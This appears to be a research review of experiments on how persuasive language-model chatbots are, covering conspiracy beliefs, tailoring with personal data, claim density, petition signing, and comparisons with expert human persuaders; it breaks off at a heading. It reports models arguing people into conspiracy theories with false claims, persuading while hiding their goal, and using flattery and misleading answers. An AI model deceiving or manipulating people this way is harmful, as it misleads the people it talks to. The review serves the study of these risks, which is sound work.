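*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), is the best-known attempt to change a belief by starting from it. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then argued against the theory by answering those reasons. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, belief fell by 20%.

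Two people who think the moon landing was faked may need different answers, because one is puzzled by the waving flag and the other distrusts the government. If tailored answers weaken their belief, that alone doesn't show how much of the effect came from addressing their personal reasons and how much came from good evidence that would have persuaded anyone.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its experiments concerned conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some participants discussed their theory with a large language model, some read a fixed list of information, and others talked with the model about something irrelevant. Discussing the theory reduced belief by 7.0 points out of 100 in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the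 Kirk experiment, compared with the irrelevant conversation. Compared with the list, it reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, respectively.

The list alone therefore had an effect of only about a point. The conversation added most of the effect, plausibly by answering personal objections, presenting more evidence, or making people pay attention because they had to reply. A researcher could isolate the effect of tailoring by giving some participants a conversation that answers someone else's reasons.

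In the Trump experiment, the strength of people's initial belief made no significant difference to how much they changed their minds. In the Kirk experiment, firmer believers changed slightly more, though their belief also had more room to fall.

### The same method in the other direction

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can argue people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. This design largely avoids the ceiling problem, since average belief in the first experiment started at 55 out of 100, leaving about as much room to move up as down.

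| Model and instructions | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy rule, GPT-4o was on average about as effective arguing for a theory as arguing against it. But arguing against a theory produced more very large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

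A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting theories by roughly two thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. It still raised belief, often by arranging true facts so that they implied a false conclusion. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with about 89% of Gemini's. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that false claims are useless for persuasion.

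When the standard and unrestricted versions of GPT-4o argued for a theory, participants rated them as more collaborative but not more biased, and said they gave more new information and better arguments. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its initial level.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they were to share them. After the model argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant.

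### Falsehoods that fit the reader's politics

These participants were unsure about their theories, so we can't tell from the results whether an AI's falsehoods work better on people whose politics they suit. People already believe falsehoods more when they suit their politics. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), participants rated the accuracy of fake headlines at 3.23 on average when the headlines suited their politics and 2.08 when they did not. The gap was larger for real news, which suggests that people are more inclined to believe any news that suits their politics, not just false news.

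To find out whether an AI is more persuasive when it agrees with what people already believe, researchers have to compare changes in belief rather than levels of belief. If an AI's explanation added half a point to the rating of every fake headline, people would still believe headlines that fit their views more than those that didn't, but the AI would have persuaded both sides equally.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), AI labels that called false headlines true increased belief in them (β = 0.71), and deceptive explanations increased it further (β = 0.32). These are averages over all readers, so they don't show whether the deception worked better on one political side. Readers' prior politics can also matter regardless of what the AI does. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*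 (2023), people were less likely to believe true but uncongenial headlines when the model's fact-check was uncertain, whether or not they chose to read it.

Two earlier studies that Frantzi and colleagues cite had contrasting results. In one, people were more persuaded by a model aligned with their values, and sometimes shifted away from its position when it wasn't aligned. In the other, people were more vulnerable to deceptive rhetoric when the message contradicted their beliefs, perhaps again because someone who already accepts a falsehood can't come to believe it much more.

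## Conversation experiments on personal data, strategy and action

A chatbot can tailor its arguments without data on the person, because people reveal their concerns as they talk. A resident who writes that £40 is too much for pensioners has told the chatbot which objection to answer. To measure what personal data adds, researchers must have the same model talk to everyone but give it profiles of only some people. Two teams did this with political questions. The first team's best-known figure, an 81% increase, comes from a different comparison.

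### Debates with and without personal details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 live online debates with 900 Americans. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

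The 81.2% is an increase in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40 in 100 people would end a debate at or above a certain level of agreement with their opponent. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 in 100 people. The probability rises by 15 percentage points, a relative increase of 37%, so "81% more likely to agree" would be wrong.

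The figure also compares GPT-4 given personal details with human opponents who had none, so it combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the data. The table shows the comparisons separately.

| Comparison | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with details against people without | +81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |
| GPT-4 without details against people without | +21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
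| People with details against people without | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4 with details against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to 127.6% |

Only the last row measures the tailoring effect for GPT-4. The article originally reported this difference as significant (p = .04) and concluded that GPT-4 did much better with personal details than without them. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct p-value is .07, and the correction states that this comparison alone can't establish that tailoring helped. With only 150 debates on each side, the data are compatible both with no effect and with personal details doubling the odds.

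In every group except the one that debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Defending a position for ten minutes may have made it more convincing to them. Some of GPT-4's advantage could therefore come from preventing this self-persuasion, which would matter less when a resident only reads or asks about a levy.

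If the personal details did help, it isn't clear how GPT-4 used them. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between its tailored and untailored texts, and suggest that it may have raised different points. GPT-4 had little room to do more, since its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. Its human opponents were ordinary survey participants, whereas later work such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used expert persuaders.

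### The value of a profile in a much larger experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring with far more people. In three experiments, 42,357 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, giving 76,977 responses. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Giving the model personal data, or using that data to train it or select its replies, increased attitude change by 0.43 points on a 0 to 100 scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Untailored conversations moved people by 8.5 points, so tailoring added about 5% to the effect. It never added more than 1 point with any method or in any experiment.

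This result is compatible with the debates by Salvi and colleagues. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.43 points correspond to roughly 5% higher odds, well inside the debates' interval of −2.9% to 127.6%. Detecting an effect this small without adjusting for prior attitudes would take about 19,500 people per group, and the debates had 150.

However, the 0.43-point effect measures only the benefit of knowing about people beforehand. Everyone in this comparison had a conversation, so the untailored model could still respond to what they wrote, and the total benefit of adapting to a person may be larger. In the same experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attitudes 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points. Answering people's objections may explain part of the difference, but a conversation also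 takes longer and contains more arguments. In smaller experiments, Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversations over a generic message.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the small tailoring effect supports theories in which most people respond to a message in much the same way. It could equally mean that models are bad at guessing who will respond to what. The formula for choosing among 12 drafts can represent both possibilities. Let σ be how much the effect of a draft varies from reader to reader, and ρ how well the model predicts this variation from a profile. A gain of 0.43 points then implies

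$$0.43 \approx 1.63 \times \rho \times \sigma, \quad \text{so} \quad \rho \times \sigma \approx 0.26$$

Readers might differ by only 0.5 points, with the model predicting the differences fairly well (ρ = 0.5), or by 2.6 points, with the model barely predicting them (ρ = 0.1). In the second case, a better profile or a better model could make tailoring several times as effective. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, so the question remains open for later models.

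### Strategy and training

Other changes to the chatbot made a larger difference. The table gives the main ones, in points of attitude change.

| Change | Added effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
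| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) | 7.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |

The figure for computing power is projected from a line fitted across all the models. Among commercial models alone, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart, more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

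Telling the model to use facts and evidence (the information strategy) was 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which tailor the conversation by starting from the person's own values or views, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing requires the model to identify those values, and a wrong guess can backfire, as Reinero and colleagues found. Deep canvassing uses part of a short conversation for listening. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see AI as less empathic, so the same strategies could work better for human canvassers.

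Reward-model selection raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was a copy of GPT-4o, so the complete system was neither small nor cheap to develop.

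To estimate how persuasive AI might be with all these methods combined, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their model, strategy, training and use of personal data. These conversations moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. Judging by its effect when measured separately, tailoring can account for very little of this.

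Hackenburg and colleagues presented these findings in their preprint as contrary to popular concerns about tailoring. In the published abstract, they wrote only that tailoring and larger models "had smaller effects". The later wording is better because the tailoring effect is small but statistically clear.

### Claim density as an explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = .87). Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

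If each additional claim increases persuasion by 0.30 points, the number of claims a method adds should predict how much it helps.

| Change | Extra claims | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most persuasive combination against average conversation | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | 1.15 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models in the last experiment | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

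Claim density can explain most of the advantage of the best combination, but only about a seventh of the gain from reward-model selection. The reward model must have selected for something besides more claims, perhaps claims that answered the person's objection. The first few claims may also matter more than later ones, in which case a straight-line estimate understates the effect of adding an early one.

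The causal evidence is also incomplete because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategy, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence can also make a chatbot more confident or long-winded. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was .77, but with only eight strategies, the confidence interval runs from .09 to .99. A direct test would give people conversations of the same length and tone with different numbers of facts.

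### Less accurate as it persuades more

A web-connected version of GPT-4o rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at .84 with those of human fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. But accuracy was lower in several of the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

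The number of false claims rose even faster than the percentage of claims that were false, because the model also made more claims. With the information strategy, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 38% (about 10) were inaccurate, compared with 22% of fewer than 10 claims (about 2) with the other strategies. Conversations using the most persuasive combination contained roughly 7 inaccurate claims, compared with 1 in the average conversation.

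Newer models weren't necessarily more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model and about 13 percentage points higher than for GPT-3.5.

These results don't show that the false claims caused the persuasion. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of true ones that support its side. To test whether false claims persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect did not change significantly (−0.73 points, p = .157), which they take as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. The test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one extra false claim in a conversation with 25 claims.

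Stronger evidence comes from their comparison of all the conditions, where inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods probably matter more when the facts favour the other side, as the accuracy rule in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments suggests.

Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same, so greater accuracy doesn't always make a model less persuasive. For the council, a chatbot with a checked list of facts about the river could therefore be as persuasive as one without one, though none of these experiments tested such a list.

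One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the initial attitude change. An initial shift of 9 points, for example, would shrink to 3 or 4. These figures measure the effect of the whole conversation, so they don't show whether tailored arguments have a longer-lasting effect than untailored ones.

### Voters and candidates

Opinions about a candidate may be harder to change than opinions about a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this around real elections, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the results. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Support for the chatbot's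 candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers found much larger effects in Canada and Poland, around 10 points among people who had initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. A conversation about legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts also moved opinions by 10 points or more. The effect may have been smaller in the US presidential election because people had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris. This would fit the claim-density account, since facts should have more influence when they are new. American voters may also keep supporting their candidate out of party loyalty, whatever they learn.

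Conversations about policies changed more minds than conversations about the candidates' personalities. The researchers also checked the chatbots' messages for 27 persuasive strategies. Using facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite the instruction to be factual.

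All the chatbots tailored their arguments, so these experiments measured the effect of tailored conversations but not how much the tailoring contributed. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the work. A chatbot that hides its purpose might have a larger effect.

### Does the information strategy work for newer models?

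The information strategy did not reliably help later models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in total on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. It compares the information instruction used by Hackenburg and colleagues with a plain instruction to persuade. For the second experiment, run in November 2025, the table shows the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

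| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |

The loss for OpenAI's models is the most convincing difference, because GPT-4.1 also showed a loss in the first experiment (from 17.1 to 12.7 points). The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, because in the first experiment they were under 1 point, well within the margin of error.

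One possible explanation is that newer models already use plenty of facts, so an instruction to focus on facts mostly removes other strategies. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the plain instruction produced more appeals to moral values, and that GPT-5 with the plain instruction often suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. Of the ten strategies they examined, these calls to action had the strongest link with attitude change, while sources and numbers had no significant link.

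Lin and colleagues found the opposite for calls to vote, but neither finding is causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition once the person has started to agree, which would make the suggestion look persuasive even if it had no effect. Lin and colleagues did test the role of facts experimentally, by forbidding some chatbots to use them. But as Chen, Kalla and Le point out, the ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so a smaller effect doesn't prove that the missing facts were responsible.

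### From opinions to signatures and donations

All of these experiments measured what people thought or how they expected to vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) measured what people did. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. They talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing this goal. Control groups discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

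To sign the petition, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed these steps. The conversation increased the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave £0.08 more of their bonus to the organisation, and they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with it instead of switching to another charity. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, on a button that raised funds, but this difference was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. In the second experiment, the conversation made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a £0.25 donation to the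 organisation.

Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. A 19.7-point increase in a yes-or-no outcome is at least 0.39 standard deviations, so the conversations changed actions more than attitudes. Opinions are usually easier to change than actions, but here participants were asked for a signature during the conversation and could sign immediately afterwards.

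The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
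| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid descriptions | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not acting | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Show what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Present facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

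The overall average implies that the four strategies without an exact figure increased signing by about 19 points on average. Emotional activation therefore worked, but there is little evidence that it worked much better than facts. The margin of error on the difference between two strategies is about 4 points, so the gap between 19 and 16.2 points could be due to chance. The 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and information on the issue is too large to be due to chance.

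This experiment is a fairer test of emotion than most earlier ones, because the researchers assigned the strategy at random and measured both attitudes and actions. However, it can't separate the effects of outrage and empathy, because the strategy used both.

### Why effects on attitudes didn't predict effects on action

Giving information on the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition, but the worst for getting signatures. Similarly, in the first experiment, the information strategy increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mix of 200 randomly generated instructions, but the two increased signing about equally (12 and 13 points).

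The researchers also correlated the effects on petition support with the effects on signing. The correlation was .05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment and .18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions, with 95% confidence intervals from about −.5 to .5 and from −.6 to .8. Random error in the estimated effects also pulls the correlations towards zero. A moderate relationship between the two kinds of effect therefore remains possible.

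Self-reported learning provides better evidence of different mechanisms. Conditions where participants reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes (correlations of .87 and .85 in the two experiments), but not on signing (−.15 and −.16). The signing correlations have the same wide uncertainty, but the contrast appeared in both experiments.

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the pattern wasn't just a result of supporters being near the top of the attitude scale. The pattern also fits the results for voters, where chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening support for a candidate.

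The resident in the flood example who already backs the levy would learn little from more facts about the river. She may just not have signed a petition for it yet, and a chatbot could get her to sign by helping her choose a time to do it. The resident who objects on behalf of pensioners needs an answer to that objection, and even if the answer makes her less hostile, she may still be far from signing.

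This suggests that the council could use data on prior attitudes to send arguments to the undecided and ask supporters to act, instead of rewording one argument for each person. Studies of tailoring can miss this use, and none of these experiments tested it. The petition experiments did not vary the personal data the model received, and the experiments that did vary it measured only attitudes, so the effect of tailoring on action is still unknown.

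### Paid attention and easy actions

People in these studies were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics, but outside a survey most people can close the window. GPT-4o moved opinion by 9.0 points in a conversation and by 6.1 points with a written message. At those rates, conversations produce more total change only if at least two thirds as many people take part in them as would read the message. If half of a town reads a letter from the council and one resident in twenty talks to the council's chatbot, the letter changes average opinion by about 3 points and the chatbot by less than half a point.

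Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that long, information-dense conversations may be the hardest kind to get people to have voluntarily. All eight strategies in the petition experiments had fairly similar effects on signing, and the researchers suggest that getting people to engage at all may matter more than choosing the right technique. The relative sizes of the effects probably hold up better outside the experiments than the absolute sizes. Weighting the 2025 results to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed them, but weighting on these traits can't correct for how willing people are to talk.

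The actions were also easy. Signing required a name and an email address and took a minute or two, and much of the money was a bonus that participants had just received. The petitions came from charities and campaign groups with causes such as protecting trees or reducing child poverty. None were for lower taxes or less immigration, so the results may not apply to the whole political spectrum.

Some people may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The control groups could sign the same petitions, but they hadn't just spent seven minutes in a conversation that encouraged it. Requiring a real name and email address makes insincere signatures less likely but doesn't rule them out. A control group that read a short written appeal would have helped address this problem, and would also have shown how many of the extra signatures depended on having a conversation.

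## Comparisons with human persuaders

The council could have either a chatbot or a volunteer answer residents' messages. Until about 2025, the evidence suggested that the two would persuade about the same number of residents. Newer models have since been more persuasive than expert persuaders in typed conversation. These comparisons also help explain where AI's persuasiveness comes from, because appealing to emotion and understanding the other person are supposed to be human strengths.

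### Years of rough equality

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI agents were as persuasive as people overall. The agents included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so the result is weak evidence about language models. In 2024, Anthropic compared arguments written by its Claude models with ones written by people. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last, and the newest tested, Claude 3 Opus, was about as persuasive as the human writers, with no statistically significant difference.

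In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues showed 4,955 Americans messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged, written by either GPT-4 or political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages moved opinion 2 to 3 points further than the consultants' on average. This lead came from positions the American right usually favours, and on the others the two were about equally persuasive.

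That experiment also tested messages that GPT-4 wrote in the language and beliefs of the reader's party, without naming the party. Compared with GPT-4's ordinary messages, these did 1.2 points better when arguing for a position and 1.3 points worse when arguing against one, but neither difference was significant. Participants could identify the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have been bad at imitating the parties.

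*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. They provided 12 comparisons between a language model and people. The meta-analysis expresses each one as Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right) \times \frac{\text{mean for AI} - \text{mean for people}}{SD}$$

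where N is the number of participants in both groups together. The average was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a lead for AI of 0.3 points, and at most about 1.4.

An estimated 76% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance (the I² statistic). An average near zero can therefore include some comparisons in which AI was more persuasive and others in which people were.

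The researchers tested whether results varied with the model, the subject and whether people read one message or had a conversation. No factor had a significant effect alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, conversations favoured AI by 0.49 standard deviations more than single messages did.

This second result is much weaker than it looks. Each of the seven studies had its own combination of model, format and subject, and an equation with six coefficients would fit almost any results from them. The equation also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is implausible. Its coefficients for Claude in a quiz sum to −0.07, slightly behind people, but the only quiz study in the set found Claude clearly more persuasive than people.

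### Quizzes with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid when they succeeded. Earlier comparisons often used human persuaders who had no reason to try hard. The study had 1,242 participants, who were either quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a person or with Claude. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for, which was wrong about half the time.

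When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. These rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway. A better measure of persuasion is the change in accuracy from the 70.2% scored by people who worked alone.

| Persuader | Change in accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Change when arguing for the wrong answer |
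|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Person | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. People initially followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often, but its rate fell by about a point with each question while the human rate stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, so people probably became suspicious after noticing that it had misled them. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, but this evidence is weaker because the human results came from the earlier study.

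Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the text that could explain Claude's lead. Claude used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and these accounted for roughly a fifth of the lead. Emotional tone explained none of it, because Claude's messages were about as positive as people's. However, the measure of tone only ran from negative to positive, so it couldn't distinguish a frightening message from a sad one.

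Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found AI more persuasive than humans. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and could then change their answers. They followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the strategy most closely linked to success, but this may be because advisers find it easier to compliment someone who is already starting to agree.

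The same project suggests that AI's lead may not shrink so quickly on political questions such as the levy, where nobody can show residents the right answer. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded 21% of people on the final question, compared with 48% when they didn't reveal it.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

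Some comparisons put the human persuader at a disadvantage. In an experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, every chatbot changed opinions on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and let people reply.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues released in June 2026, compared human and AI persuaders using the same chat interface. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic. The six AI models,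 which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all instructed to rely on information.

The researchers sought two groups of expert human persuaders. For the first, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. For the second, they recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

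| Human persuaders | Number | Attitude change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as random laypeople did, so skill clearly matters. But no human persuader's estimated effect was higher than AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

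These leads are far larger than the meta-analysis would suggest. The newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of its 12 comparisons used single messages, and in five of those seven, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote the messages. The later study used stronger models in conversation, with a strategy already known to work.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to give that charity some of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same, with instructions to explain what a donation achieves. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' gain. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type their appeals, whereas their experience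 came from talking to people.

Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion. The largest gaps were for helping the person plan a donation, building their commitment and explaining the donation's impact. High ratings on all seven may partly reflect a good general impression of Claude, so they are weak evidence about which technique worked.

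### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment changed conditions for both the debaters and the AI to narrow the gap between them. First, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

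The debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, up from about 3 to 4.6 per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The researchers also tested a version of the AI restricted to the debaters' average length and response time. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, but the restricted version aimed for about 51 words and waited about 92 seconds. With these restrictions, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

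This experiment provides the best evidence on why AI is more persuasive than humans, because participants were randomly assigned to the restricted version. Those who got it rated the AI's arguments and how much they learned about 12 points lower, while ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. The number of claims dropped from about 37 to 12. The researchers conclude that AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can supply, which is consistent with earlier findings on claim density.

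Their own figures suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. The restricted AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters. Suppose that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points, so going from 4.6 to 12 should be worth

$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln(12/4.6)}{\ln(37/12)} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

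By this rough calculation, the restricted AI should have won by 3.6 points, but it only tied. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them better, or the long waits may have made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to information. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

In these conversations, AI used fewer words expressing complete certainty than people did, and adjusting for those words did not reduce its lead. This casts doubt on whether the confident wording that Liu and colleagues identified explains AI's advantage.

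The human persuaders also reported that, in 71% of their conversations, they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points, so there is no sign here that these approaches gave experts an advantage AI couldn't match. However, persuaders chose their own approach, perhaps using stories when facts had failed, so the comparison with fact-led conversations may understate how well stories work.

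### What remained after 5 to 10 months

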